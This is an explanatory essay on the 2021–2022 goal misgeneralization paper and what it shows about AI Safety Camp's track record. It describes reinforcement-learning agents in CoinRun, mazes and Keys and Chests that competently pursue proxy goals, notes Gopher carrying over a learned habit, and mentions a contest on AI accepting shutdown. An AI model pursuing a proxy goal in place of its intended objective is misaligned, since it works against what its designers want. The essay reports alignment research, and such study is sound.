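# The goal misgeneralization paper and what it shows about AI Safety Camp

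## AI Safety Camp and the problem the team chose

"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" is a machine-learning paper that appeared in 2022 at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's leading conferences. It demonstrates that an AI system that learns by trial and error can keep its skill in unfamiliar surroundings but use it for the wrong purpose. The work began in early 2021 as a team project at AI Safety Camp, a part-time programme in which small groups of people, mostly new to research on the risks of AI, spend a few months on a project. The camp's organisers cite the paper when they seek funding, according to Sam Holton and Misha Yagudin, whom they commissioned to assess the programme. How far the paper supports their case for funding depends on what the camp gave the team and how many other projects produced similar results.

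### Where the camp came from

In 2017 Linda Linsefors was looking for other people to do AI safety research with. At a conference in London that November, she formed a vague plan to rent a venue and invite others to try doing research there. Tom McGrath overheard her describing it, Remmelt Ellen joined soon after, and Nandi Schoots and David Kristoffersson found the group online. The volunteers planned a pilot for a dozen people on Gran Canaria, but about thirty applied, so they booked a whole hostel. In April 2018 twenty participants spent ten days there in five teams. The camp cost €11,572 and followed about six weeks of online preparation.

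Few experienced safety researchers had time to train anyone, and people who already took the problem seriously had no obvious next step towards working on it. The organisers designed the camp to provide that step while using little expert time. From the start, they hoped that a full-sized camp would produce at least three paper drafts that other researchers thought promising, a much lower bar than a paper at ICML. They also hoped that at least three of its participants would find funding or a research post within a year.

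The organisers said the camp would not try to persuade sceptics and would have no teachers. Applicants needed enough knowledge to contribute, but not a research record.

Charlie Steiner, an independent researcher who interviewed a sample of participants and mentors in early 2022, described the people the camp attracts in *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp* (2022). Most had already spent a year or more thinking about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. They had good technical skills but little research experience, and reminded him of students early in graduate school. He guessed that the camp was about 35 per cent a way for people to test whether the work suited them, 30 per cent a way to signal ability to employers, and only 15 per cent a way to get research done. Steiner was an outsider and had not heard from the organisers, but Holton and Yagudin also saw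 new researchers as the camp's main product, ahead of research.

### The fifth camp, January to May 2021

The fifth camp ran online from 23 January to 30 May 2021. The fourth had moved online in a hurry because of Covid, and Ellen, who still coordinates the programme, counts it among the two weakest. Thirty-nine people applied for the fifth. The organisers interviewed 28 and accepted 23, and 22 took part. The acceptance rate was high, at nearly 60 per cent, but if Steiner's description is accurate, much of the selection had already happened when people decided whether to apply.

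The organisers give conflicting figures for the number of teams. Their running tally has twelve, but Ellen's round-up of the results, *How teams went about their research at AI Safety Camp* (2021), describes six and names 23 members, one of whom was an organiser. Twelve teams would average fewer than two people each, so six is almost certainly right.

Applicants were interviewed, and those admitted discussed possible topics, settled on proposals and formed teams. One team set out to build a working version of a cautious learning agent that the researcher Michael Cohen had described on paper. A member of that team, David Reber, received a $3,273 grant for the work in April, during the camp. The teams read up on their subjects together, worked in intensive sprints and presented their findings at a final weekend online, and most planned to continue afterwards.

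Later editions have kept much of this outline. Linsefors's calendar for the ninth camp, *AI Safety Camp 2024* (2023), has an opening weekend in mid-January, fifteen weeks of research with a weekly team meeting, and four days of presentations at the end of April. Participants chose their own projects in 2021, but those in the 2026 edition joined projects that already existed when they applied (*AI Safety Camp 11*).

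The teams had little supervision. Two of the six listed a research mentor, one Cohen and the other Peter Vamplew. The goal misgeneralization team listed none, though it got advice from established researchers outside the camp. Steiner found that most mentors, unless they put in long hours, left decisions to the team and mainly gave occasional advice and proofread. In the fifth camp's feedback forms, 19 respondents rated mentoring and feedback 3.58 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.22 for how teams formed and 3.32 for their own productivity. Oliver Habryka, a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, had called thin mentoring his biggest concern about earlier camps, and he reprinted that judgement in the fund's *May 2021* grant report, which announced $85,000 for the camp.

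Very little of that money can have gone to the fifth camp, because the organisers entered the $85,000 in the sixth camp's accounts. They ran the fifth on savings from the fourth and spent $10,191, or $463 per participant. No public breakdown shows whether this includes pay for the organisers or computing time for the teams. The goal misgeneralization team also had support from the foundation Open Philanthropy, so the camp's spending is not the project's full cost. Neither side seems to have published the amount of that support.

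Steiner put a camp project at "about a hundred hours of work". No weekly figure is available for the fifth camp, but his estimate can be compared with the hours other camps required. For the sixth camp, adamShimi (2021), in *Applications for AI Safety Camp 2022 Now Open!*, asked for one hour on a normal workday and seven on each day of a weekend sprint. Over the fifth camp's eighteen working weeks, that schedule would have come to 90 hours plus sprints, or 118 hours with two sprint weekends. The ninth camp required at least five hours a week for fifteen weeks, a minimum of 75 hours.

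A hundred hours is therefore a fair estimate of what the camp asked of each person, though nobody has published time logs. The goal misgeneralization team had three members and an outside collaborator, so at that rate the whole project would have taken roughly 400 hours, not counting any work after May.

### Reward, proxies and two ways to fail

Reinforcement learning is a little like teaching a dog to fetch the newspaper. Every morning the paper lands beside the garden gate, the dog brings it in, and its owner gives it a biscuit. The dog corresponds to an agent, a program that observes its situation and chooses an action. The biscuit corresponds to a reward, which is a number. Training adjusts the agent in many small steps, making well-rewarded behaviour more likely.

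Suppose the newspaper lands in the rose bed this morning. This morning is out-of-distribution, meaning that it differs systematically from the mornings on which the dog learned. Until today, "fetch the newspaper" and "run to the gate and fetch what is there" earned the dog the same biscuits. Running to the gate is a proxy, a goal that correlates with the intended one in training but can diverge from it later.

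The dog can now fail in two ways. The change might confuse it so much that it blunders around the lawn and gets stuck in a hedge. This is a capability generalization failure, because the dog's skill has broken down. Or the dog might run to the gate as skillfully as ever, dodge a passing bicycle, and bring back a flowerpot. This is goal misgeneralization, because the dog has competently done the wrong thing. In 2021, the team still called it an objective robustness failure.

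A real dog would soon notice the missing biscuits, but an agent usually doesn't learn from missing rewards during a test because researchers normally stop its training first.

A little notation makes it clear why a correct reward does not rule this out. Write *R* for the intended reward and *π* for the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions. Training searches for a policy that makes the expected total reward as large as possible:

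*J*(*π*) = E[ Σₜ *γ*ᵗ *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) ]

Here *s*ₜ and *a*ₜ are the situation and the action at step *t*, *γ* is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for slightly less, and the average is over the situations in training. If a second reward function, *R*′, rewards the proxy but equals *R* in every situation the agent can meet during training, then every policy scores the same under both. Even if the designers wrote *R* perfectly, no amount of training on those situations can favour the intended goal over the proxy. Which one the agent learns depends on its inductive biases, meaning the tendency of the network and the training method to produce some solutions rather than others. In practice, the agent may also learn a proxy that is only nearly always right, if that proxy is easier to learn than the intended goal.

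Both kinds of failure produce a low score in the test, so someone has to look at what the agent did to tell them apart. The team also used behavior to describe an agent's goal, without assuming that the network wants anything. The intended objective is the reward in training, and the behavioral objective is what the agent appears to pursue.

The distinction matters for safety because incompetence tends to limit the damage a system does, and a system that plans well and avoids obstacles on the way to the wrong goal lacks that limit.

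### What was missing in early 2021

Evan Hubinger and four co-authors had made the theoretical case two years earlier, in "Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019). They separated two questions that people often confused. One is whether the reward expresses what the designers want. The other, which they named inner alignment, is whether the trained system pursues that reward. They worried most about a system that has itself become an optimiser, searching through possible actions for those that serve some internal objective. That objective could match the reward throughout training and diverge from it afterwards, even if the reward contained no mistake.

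Safety researchers already had a famous illustration of the first question. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent rewarded for hitting targets learned to circle a lagoon collecting them and never finished the race. Anyone could see from a few seconds of video that the reward was wrong. The team knew of no similarly explicit demonstration for the second question, though Hubinger had suggested a maze and Matthew Barnett had sketched a game with keys and chests. The team set out to build working examples, which it hoped would convince machine-learning researchers who had no particular interest in safety.

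This was a good problem for people with four months of spare time. The team claimed that such failures can happen in trained agents, and one clear case is enough to establish that. It would not show how common the failures are or whether much larger systems have them. The team also defined the failure by behaviour, more broadly than Hubinger and his co-authors had defined their central worry, so it did not have to examine a network's internals and prove that they contained an optimiser.

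The materials were also readily available. Procgen is a public collection of simple video games that generate new levels automatically, so a researcher can train an agent in one version of a game and test it in another with an object moved. The agents are neural networks that are small by the field's standards, and training them does not require a large laboratory's computers.

Another team at the same camp started without such materials. Dougherty, Greenberg and Kwiatkowski wanted to know whether a reputation system would stop simulated agents from exhausting a shared resource. They spent several months, most of the programme, building their own version of a game that DeepMind had described. When they could finally run an experiment, the final presentations were close. The reputation system had almost no effect on the agents' rewards, and they had little time to try anything else. They later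 thought they should have adapted DeepMind's code. A delay of months nearly ruins a four-month project, but their question was also harder, so the environment does not account for the whole difference between the two teams.

### What acceptance at ICML means

Machine-learning researchers publish their main results at conferences more than in journals. The top venues are the main tracks of ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR. Workshops at these conferences do not count as top venues, since they review papers less strictly and often accept unfinished work. An ICML workshop accepted a version of the goal misgeneralization paper in 2021, and ICML's main track accepted the paper in 2022.

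ICML received about 5,600 submissions in 2022 and accepted about 1,230, or 22 per cent. Several researchers review each submission without knowing who wrote it, the authors reply, and more senior reviewers recommend a decision. Acceptance means the reviewers judged the work new, sound and interesting enough to rank in roughly the top fifth of submissions. That is a real achievement for first-time researchers, and most submissions from doctoral students and staff at established laboratories face the same odds.

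Peer review is a noisy judgement. In 2021 NeurIPS sent nearly 900 submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed about 23 per cent of them. One committee rejected about half the papers that the other accepted. Reviewers also do not normally rerun the experiments. Because they assess only the manuscript, they have no reason to ask how many hours it took, who advised the authors, or how much of it existed when a camp ended.

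## How the project grew into an ICML paper

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) ends with a statement of who did what. Comparing that statement with the 2021 versions shows fairly well which parts existed when the camp finished and which came later.

The first version, from May 2021, had five authors: Jack Koch, Lauro Langosco, Jacob Pfau, James Le and Lee Sharkey. The first four were the team at the camp, and Sharkey collaborated with them. Including Sharkey raises the estimate for the whole project from 400 hours to about 500.

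Koch and Langosco independently proposed building a demonstration of the failure. Sharkey suggested the Procgen games and thought of the test in CoinRun, which became the main example. Koch, Langosco, Sharkey and Pfau set up and trained the CoinRun agent together. Langosco and Pfau modified the games, and Langosco ran the long series of training runs in which the team varied one setting at a time. Le's name is on the 2021 versions but not the ICML paper, and the statement has no entry for him, so his part in the project is not on record.

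Hubinger and Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, advised the team throughout, and Max Chiswick, one of the camp's organisers, helped adapt the training code.

### CoinRun

CoinRun is a platform game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for touching the coin, which ends the level. The agent sees only the pixels on the screen. In the standard game the levels all differ, but the coin is always at the far right, next to a wall.

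The team trained its agent on 100,000 of these levels for 200 million time steps, which took about 30 hours on one data-centre graphics card. The agent became good at the game, but in every training level, getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end required the same behaviour.

For the test, the team put the coin somewhere random but reachable. The agent still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level, where there was no longer anything to collect. Sometimes it hit the coin by accident. It scored low even though its skill was intact, and the pattern held across ten training runs with different random seeds. The team also tested an agent that other researchers had trained and published, and it ran past the coin too.

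A capability generalization failure in the same game looks quite different. In their conference slides, Langosco and colleagues illustrated one by changing the picture's contrast, which corrupts what the agent sees.

Next the team tested how much variety in training would fix the problem by training more agents with the coin placed randomly in 0 to 20 per cent of the levels. Doing this in just 2 per cent, or about 2,000 levels in 100,000, greatly reduced the failures, and larger shares reduced them further. Adam Shimi, a researcher who commented on the results in 2021, estimated from the team's chart that going from none to 2 per cent cut the failures by a factor of three.

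Some arithmetic shows why this is a little surprising. If a share *q* of the training levels has a random coin, the expected reward becomes

*J*(*π*) = (1 − *q*) *J*_end(*π*) + *q* *J*_random(*π*)

where *J*_end is the average reward on levels with the coin at the end and *J*_random the average on the others. When *q* is zero, running right is as good as seeking the coin. When *q* is 0.02, running right costs at most 0.2 points out of 10 on average. That was enough to shift most of the behaviour in CoinRun, but there is no guarantee that training will remove so small a loss.

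*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that training that comes close to the highest average reward can still leave an agent with the wrong goal. It also proves that goal misgeneralization is ruled out when training minimises worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between what the agent earned and the most it could have earned. An agent that runs past the coin on a rare kind of level earns nothing there, so its worst-case regret is high however rare the level is. In simple grid-based games, existing regret-based methods did better than ordinary training on random levels, though they did not always find the ideal policy.

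The CoinRun agent did not completely ignore the coin, even when every training coin had been at the end of the level. An agent that could not see the coin would still bump into it now and then, so the team worked out how often such an agent would miss it. The real agent missed it less often, so it had learned something about coins, but not enough to stop for one reliably.

### Maze, and Keys and Chests

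Hubinger had proposed the maze experiment in 2020. In the ordinary Procgen maze, a mouse looks for cheese placed at random. The team trained its agent with the cheese always in the upper right corner and then tested it on the ordinary version. The mouse went to the upper right corner instead of to the cheese.

In both games so far, the agent could choose between an object and a place. A variant of the maze removed the place from the choice. The agent trained on a yellow diagonal line that could be anywhere, and then faced a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem 89 per cent of the time in 102 trials, leaving out cases where the red line blocked the way. So it generalised by colour and not by shape. (In 2021 the objects were a yellow star and a red gem, and the team reported only that the agent "almost always" chose the star.)

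Strictly speaking, this variant shows a bias rather than a failure. The training reward did not distinguish between colour and shape, so going to the gem would be a mistake only if the designers had wanted the agent to go to lines.

Matthew Barnett had described Keys and Chests in 2019, and the team built it by adapting another Procgen maze game, Heist. The agent picks up keys, uses one key to open each chest, and earns a reward only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce and collecting them all was a good plan. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent still detoured to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless and this delayed its reward. Occasionally it got stuck trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen.

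This example is closer to what one would expect outside a toy game, because collecting keys was never a perfect stand-in for the reward. It was only a useful step towards the reward, and it happened more often, which may have made it easier to learn. The agent's goal is also hardest to identify in this example. The team described it as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests, but Shimi wondered whether the agent was collecting all the keys and then opening all the chests. Much of the agent's behaviour fits both descriptions.

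### The preprint and its first readers

The team posted the preprint in May 2021, the camp's last month, and still called the problem an objective robustness failure. On 23 June, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021) presented the experiments on LessWrong, a forum where many safety researchers discuss their work. The username jbkjr appears to be Koch's. A companion post covered terminology.

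The post already included all four demonstrations (CoinRun, the two mazes, and Keys and Chests) and the test that varied the share of randomly placed coins. Shah commented that he was glad someone had finally run these experiments, and he thought CoinRun was the clearest case of an agent keeping its skills but pursuing the wrong objective. Neel Nanda, another safety researcher, suggested cutting the videos into clips of a few seconds, because much of the boat-racing example's influence had come from how easy it was to share.

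The weakest part was an attempt to interpret the agent's network. Jacob Hilton and colleagues had published tools for studying a network trained on CoinRun, and in their analysis the coin seemed to raise the network's estimate of future reward. When the team applied the same tools to levels with the coin in random places, the coin generally no longer raised that estimate. But when the team looked for a part of the network that detected coins, it found several parts that responded to coins together with buzzsaws or coloured ground. jbkjr and Langosco called these results "somewhat inconclusive".

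Hilton replied that he had no doubt the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level, but he questioned the analysis of the network. His group had trained the model on one version of CoinRun, while the team's altered levels came from a slightly different version, so they were less familiar to the model than the team had realised. The team had also used the altered levels both to choose which parts of the network to examine and to measure those parts' influence. A part that detected coins might have had less influence on those levels and been excluded before the team could measure it. Hilton suggested choosing the parts on ordinary levels instead.

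These are good objections to the team's account of the network's internals, but they barely weaken the main result. That result is based on the agents' behavior, including that of an agent the team itself had trained on the Procgen version.

A month later the project had its first acceptance, as a poster at ICML's *Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning* workshop on 23 July 2021. The workshop's *Accepted Papers* list, which has 108 entries, names all five members of the original group on the paper. Langosco also had a paper on the list with different co-authors and on an unrelated subject, so he was not new to machine-learning research. In the abstract for the poster, in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and Sharkey already claimed the first explicit demonstrations of the failure and a partial account of its causes. The ICML abstract a year later repeated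 both claims in nearly the same words.

### A new co-author and a new name

David Krueger joined after the preprint. The ICML paper lists Krueger and Langosco as affiliated with the University of Cambridge. Krueger proposed the formal definition and one further experiment, and he made what the statement calls "major contributions to the writing and presentation". Krueger, Koch, Langosco and Sharkey wrote the manuscript.

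Shah coined the new name. He was working on his own paper about the same problem, which the ICML paper cites as forthcoming. Shah's paper, *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), came out that October and treated the failure as one that learning algorithms in general can have, not just reinforcement learning agents. The former camp team therefore made the term public before Shah did.

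For Krueger's extra experiment, the team went back to the maze. During training, they placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, instead of always in the corner, and made that region larger from one agent to the next. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere. But agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large, even though the corner no longer predicted exactly where the cheese was. This result is less encouraging than the one from CoinRun, where a few randomly placed coins helped a lot. One plausible reason is that those coins could be anywhere in the level, whereas heading for the corner of the maze still brought the mouse close to cheese placed nearby.

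### The definition

In 2021 the team had judged what an agent's goal was by watching its behaviour. Krueger suggested building a definition on earlier work by Laurent Orseau and colleagues, who had distinguished two ways of explaining behaviour. A system can be treated as an "agent", which acts to reach some goal, or as a "device", which follows a fixed table of responses to what it observes.

A dog's behavior is easier to describe by its destination if it runs to the gate from anywhere in the garden, and by its movements if it takes ten steps forward and turns left wherever it starts.

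To make this precise, write *τ* for a trajectory, the record of what a system observed and did. The definition compares two probabilities:

*p*_agt(*τ*) = Σ_R *p*_agt(*τ* | *R*) *η*_agt(*R*)

*p*_dev(*τ*) = Σ_d *p*_dev(*τ* | *d*) *η*_dev(*d*)

*p*_agt(*τ*) adds up, over every goal *R* that the system might have, the chance that something pursuing *R* would produce the trajectory *τ*, weighted by how plausible that goal was beforehand, *η*_agt(*R*). *p*_dev(*τ*) does the same for every possible device *d*. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its reward in the new conditions is low and *p*_agt(*τ*) is, on average, greater than *p*_dev(*τ*). That is, the policy scores badly, but a goal explains its behaviour better than a table of responses does.

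The inequality does not show which goal the agent is pursuing, because an agent that sought the right goal but still scored badly would also satisfy it. Finding the goal that fits best requires a further calculation that compares the individual terms in the first sum.

Orseau tested this definition to a specification by Langosco and Krueger. He used a gridworld, a flat maze of 20 by 20 squares. The researchers generated the paths by rule instead of training a network, so they knew in advance how the definition should classify each one. They imitated goal misgeneralization by moving the goal and having the path lead efficiently to its old position. They imitated a capability failure by starting the path in an unfamiliar place and having it move at random unless it crossed the familiar route.

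The scores are negative logarithms of the probabilities, so a lower score means a better explanation. For goal misgeneralization, the agent model scored 14.1 and the device model 30. The difference is 15.9, so the path is roughly *e* to the power 15.9, or 8 million, times more probable if something was pursuing a goal. For the capability failure, the agent model scored 72 and the device model 69. Neither model explains random wandering well, but the device model does slightly better, and the probability that the path came from an agent was 0.067. The definition classified both cases correctly, along with a path that reached its familiar goal and one that led to the goal wherever it was.

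This checks that the definition works in a case where the answer is already known. Langosco and colleagues acknowledged that sensible prior weights for goals are hard to choose, and that the calculation soon becomes impractical in larger settings. For CoinRun and the other games, they still relied on watching the agent and proposing a goal that fitted its behaviour.

### Two proxies in one agent

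Each agent in these games has an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimates guide changes to the actor during training, but the actor does not use them when it chooses a move, so the two can learn different things.

Sharkey, with help from Langosco, devised and ran the experiments on this. They first compared the critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than at the beginning or middle, and the coin made no significant difference. Then they made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the agent passed through the wall, so if the actor had learned what the critic had learned, it would have stopped there or come back. Instead, the agent kept moving right and went through the wall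 in all 114 cases.

So the critic had learned to assign high value to being at the wall, and the actor had learned to move right, but neither had learned to seek the coin. This also settles an ambiguity in the original test, where an agent heading for the wall would have looked the same as one heading right. It suggests that repairing the critic might not be enough, since an actor can fail to follow a correct critic.

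The result, at least in this form, seems to date from the revision. In June 2021, jbkjr and Langosco had already asked whether the actor and critic might diverge, and tracked the critic's estimate through a single run. They concluded only that the actor and critic both favoured the proxy over the coin, and did not mention a permeable wall. So the question came from the camp project, and two of the project's original authors answered it.

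### From May 2021 to July 2022

The proceedings list Langosco, Koch, Sharkey, Pfau and Krueger as authors, with the first three marked as equal contributors. Orseau joined after ICML's deadline for adding authors. In the official version, the five thank him and call his contributions "worthy of authorship", and a later version of the preprint lists him as an author. Sharkey also had support from the Long-Term Future Fund and the German Research Foundation.

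ICML chose the paper for a spotlight, a short talk. About 14 months had passed since the preprint, more than three times the length of the camp. It is unclear whether the team tried another conference in between. The camp's organisers were at one point looking out for a NeurIPS version, but no public evidence shows that the team submitted one.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 January 2021 | The fifth camp begins |
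| May 2021 | The team posts the preprint; the camp ends on 30 May |
| 23 June 2021 | Two forum posts present the experiments and discuss terminology |
| 23 July 2021 | The team has a poster at an ICML workshop |
| After the preprint (exact dates not public) | Krueger joins; the paper gains its new name, the formal definition and the experiment with the cheese region |
| After ICML's deadline for adding authors | Orseau joins and runs the gridworld test |
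| 17–23 July 2022 | ICML takes place in Baltimore, with the paper as a spotlight |

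## What the paper can prove about short research camps

### What the organisers wrote

In January 2025, AI Safety Camp was running its tenth edition and had too little money for an eleventh. It asked donors on Manifund, a crowdfunding site for charitable projects, for between $15,000 and $300,000. The lower amount would keep ten projects going without a full programme, and the higher amount would also pay for participants' stipends. The appeal lists seven papers under "Papers that came out of the camp include", starting with *Goal Misgeneralization*. It gives only titles, so donors had to look the paper up to learn that ICML had published it or who else had helped with it.

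The organisers had also used the camp's papers in an appeal in December 2023. In Arb Research's January 2024 *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, Holton and Yagudin paraphrased the organisers as saying that alumni had written "several important publications".

"Came out of the camp" fairly describes a project that began there, but it doesn't specify what the camp caused or imply that the camp is good at producing conference papers. In a discussion of AI Safety Camp's January 2024 appeal, Linsefors wrote that direct project outputs were "not a good metric" for the programme, because most of the value comes from what participants learn.

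Donors may still infer more than the organisers wrote. Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifund, gave a small sum in 2025 to support "folks who have historically produced good work". He said he had no inside view of the camp's quality and was mostly deferring to what he had read online. Lucius Bushnaq, who had attended the sixth camp, called the track record "very good". Neither was talking specifically about this paper, but a donor in Chen's position depends heavily on lists like the one in the appeal.

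### One success and a success rate

The paper shows at least that a camp project can lead to a publication at a top venue. One example is enough to prove that. This one is sound because the CoinRun, maze, and Keys and Chests experiments were public within a month of the camp's end and are still the centre of the paper that ICML accepted.

Showing that the camp caused the paper is harder, because it requires knowing what would have happened without the camp. The same people might have met anyway, or somebody else might have run the same experiments a few months later. The project's history gives some evidence on this but can't settle it.

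Whether camps are a good way to get such papers is a different matter, and a single success says very little about it. Suppose a programme has hosted a hundred teams, and each had the same independent chance *p* of producing a top-venue paper. The chance of at least one such paper is

1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰

The chance of at least one success among the hundred projects is 63 per cent if *p* is 1 per cent, and more than 99.9 per cent if *p* is 10 per cent. So a success is likely in both cases, even though the second programme is ten times as productive. Someone who first thought the two rates equally likely, and then learned only that there had been at least one success, should now give the higher rate a probability of about 61 per cent. They would learn much more by counting the successes, but they would still need to know what each project cost and what its members would otherwise have done.

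A case from 2021 is also hard to apply to later editions. Participants no longer devise their own projects, and the organisers pointed out in the 2025 appeal that the camp is no longer the only programme that trains newcomers to work together on AI safety. A group like this one would have more places to meet today, so the camp's counterfactual effect is probably smaller than it was.

### How the camp brought the group together

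The paper's acknowledgements are the strongest evidence that the camp mattered. Langosco and colleagues thank five organisers by name for bringing them together, and list the camp as a funder alongside Open Philanthropy. Krueger and Orseau joined later, so the thanks presumably refer to the original group. Acknowledgements are usually generous, but this claim is specific, and the camp's own account of the fifth edition supports it.

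That account, which AI Safety Camp published in 2021, lists Koch, Le and Pfau as the team's members and Langosco as an external collaborator, though the organisers later counted Langosco as a member. Sharkey was at the camp too, but on a different team, with Daniel Braun, Joe Kwon and Max Chiswick. That team wanted to find out what a game-playing agent's network responds to. The usual method is to adjust an image gradually until it activates a chosen part of the network as much as possible. With an agent, this works only for a single moment, because what the agent sees next depends on the game, which can't be adjusted in the same way.

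Sharkey's team therefore trained another network to imitate CoinRun, the game their agent had learned to play on procedurally generated levels. They could then search for whole sequences of play that raised or lowered the activity of a chosen part of the agent, including its estimate of future reward. The early results were promising, although the imitation game was blurry and single units in the network tended to respond to several things at once.

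The person who suggested Procgen to the goal misgeneralization team and thought of the CoinRun test was studying CoinRun agents in another project at the same camp. His later experiments on the critic also examined what raises an agent's estimate of reward. Chiswick, who helped with the training code, was an organiser and a member of Sharkey's team, and had worked on procedurally generated games at the fourth camp.

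The paper's main example seems to have come from contact between two teams that the camp had put in the same place. That is much better evidence than the fact that the paper began at a camp. Sharkey might have met Koch and Langosco some other way, since the field was small, but there is no sign that he would have met them that spring.

In their 2025 funding appeal, the organisers described the camp as a "talent funnel" for newcomers and as an "incubator" in which more experienced researchers form collaborations that outlast it. The paper is a good example of the incubator but a weaker one of the talent funnel, because at least two of its main authors already had research of their own and the camp gave them people to work with.

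### What the camp did not supply

Koch and Langosco had each proposed the demonstration independently, so the idea did not depend on the camp. But an introduction is especially useful to two people who want to run the same experiment. Barnett and Hubinger had already published designs for two of the tests, which saved the team some work.

The team also had far better advice than most beginners get. Besides Hubinger and Shah, five researchers commented on drafts: Adam Gleave, Dan Hendrycks, Edouard Harris, Robert Kirk and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov. It is unclear how many of these contacts came through the camp.

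Krueger's work on the definition and the writing is the strongest reason not to credit the camp with the ICML acceptance. He and Langosco were both at Cambridge by then, which suggests that they met through the university and not the camp. The version from before Krueger joined is known to have passed only a workshop's review. The public record doesn't show whether it could have reached the main track without him.

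Shah's own paper, which used a different set of examples, appeared in October 2022, 17 months after the preprint. AI safety researchers would probably have had working demonstrations of goal misgeneralization by the end of 2022 even if the camp team had never met. This is a rough estimate because Shah advised the team and had seen its results, so its work may have influenced his.

The camp very likely caused this group to form, and it probably brought forward the first clear demonstrations by some months, perhaps more than a year. It contributed less to the ICML acceptance, because that also took a long revision with an experienced co-author. Saying that the camp produced an ICML paper is therefore too strong, but there is even less support for saying that the paper would have happened anyway.

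### The authors before and after

Langosco's publications are the easiest to trace. His computer-science bibliography page, *Lauro Langosco di Langosco*, lists at least seven papers between 2021 and 2024. The 2021 entry, on a method for approximating probability distributions, is the unrelated work he also took to the ICML workshop. After the goal misgeneralization paper, he worked on "Unifying Grokking and Double Descent" (2023), about two puzzling patterns in how networks learn, and on two long surveys of open problems in making language models safe. He was clearly pursuing a research career, but he had at least one other machine-learning project at about the time of the camp, so his career cannot be credited entirely to the camp.

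By 2022 Sharkey was at the University of Tübingen and Pfau at the University of Edinburgh, while Koch gave no institution on the ICML paper. Sharkey later co-founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour and studies how they work internally. The organisers count two Apollo founders among the camp's alumni. Pfau went on to a doctorate at New York University. These are good outcomes, but they do not show that the camp changed anyone's career plans, since applicants to AI safety programmes often already intend to work in the field.

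Testimony from the paper's authors would help, but apart from the acknowledgement, none of them seems to have published an account of what the camp changed for them. Other alumni have described its effect on their careers. Bushnaq wrote in January 2024 that without the sixth camp there was a good chance he would never have become a safety researcher, and that his work at Apollo was still essentially the project he had begun at the camp. He had just given the camp €5,000, so he was hardly neutral, but his statement does address what would have happened to him without it. In Arb Research's survey, 4 of 24 respondents called the camp pivotal to their move into the field.

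Linsefors was more cautious about the camp's most successful alumni. She wrote in the same discussion that she was unsure "to what extent these people would have succeeded without AISC", and that she had asked Arb Research to interview them about it. Her doubt still applies to Langosco and his co-authors.

### Whether the paper mattered after ICML

The goal misgeneralization paper found an audience before ICML accepted it. Robert Miles, who makes videos explaining AI safety, contacted the team and in 2021 released "We Were Right! Real Inner Misalignment", which presents the experiments to a general audience. The video's title refers to researchers who had predicted the failure before anyone had shown it so clearly.

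The organisers also noted that a project called the Turing Prize wanted to retrospectively give the team $10,000 to donate to a charity or fund of its choice. The project had at least some connection to AI alignment, since its *Recommended Resources* is a reading list for people who want to learn about the field. But there seems to be no public announcement of an award to the team, so the offer should not count as a prize won.

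A larger competition did go ahead, run by AI Alignment Awards. It had two contests, one of them explicitly based on the team's 2021 preprint, and offered prizes of up to $100,000, although the organisers expected most to be between $1,000 and $20,000. Entrants to the goal misgeneralization contest could propose ways to prevent, detect or predict the failure, or submit new examples of it. The other contest was about making sure that powerful AI systems would accept being shut down. The competition was aimed mainly at people who had never done alignment research, so the team's project became a starting point for other newcomers. It received 118 submissions across the two contests.

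The contest shows that people in AI safety took the paper seriously, but it is weaker evidence about machine-learning researchers in general, because Langosco was one of its advisers and the organisers came from the same community as the camp. The organisers also warned that at worst the contest could be "distracting, confusing, and difficult for people to engage with".

Later research is a better test, particularly because the team's agents were small networks playing simple games. In their 2022 paper, Shah and colleagues extended the idea to other kinds of system, including DeepMind's large language model Gopher. They gave it examples of arithmetic problems in which it first had to ask the user for the values of unknown letters. When a new problem had no unknown letters, Gopher often asked an unnecessary question anyway, such as what the number 6 was. It could still do the arithmetic, but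 it seemed to have also learned to always ask a question first. The example is harmless, and it is debatable whether such a model has a goal at all, but it shows that the pattern is not limited to Procgen or to agents trained with rewards.

Work on remedies has gone beyond the team's suggestion of more varied training. The 2025 results on minimax regret are real progress on the problem the team demonstrated, though the tests still used toy settings.

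Others, including Benjamin Plaut, doubt that better training alone can be enough. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut argues that many safety failures are cases of misgeneralization, and that an AI system in general use will inevitably meet conditions unlike those it trained in. He thinks nobody can write a reward function beforehand that is right for all of them, so he wants to know how a system could detect that its situation is unfamiliar. He notes that researchers have studied this widely for image classifiers but less for systems that act, where he thinks the safety risks are greatest. The CoinRun agent, for example, would need to detect that the coin was in an unusual place before running past it.

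## How typical the paper is of the camp's output

At least four projects from the camp's first ten editions led to a paper at a top venue. The camp ran at least 101 projects in those editions, so roughly one in 25 did so. Neither number is exact, because the organisers' records have gaps and it is debatable which papers should be credited to the camp.

### The other three papers

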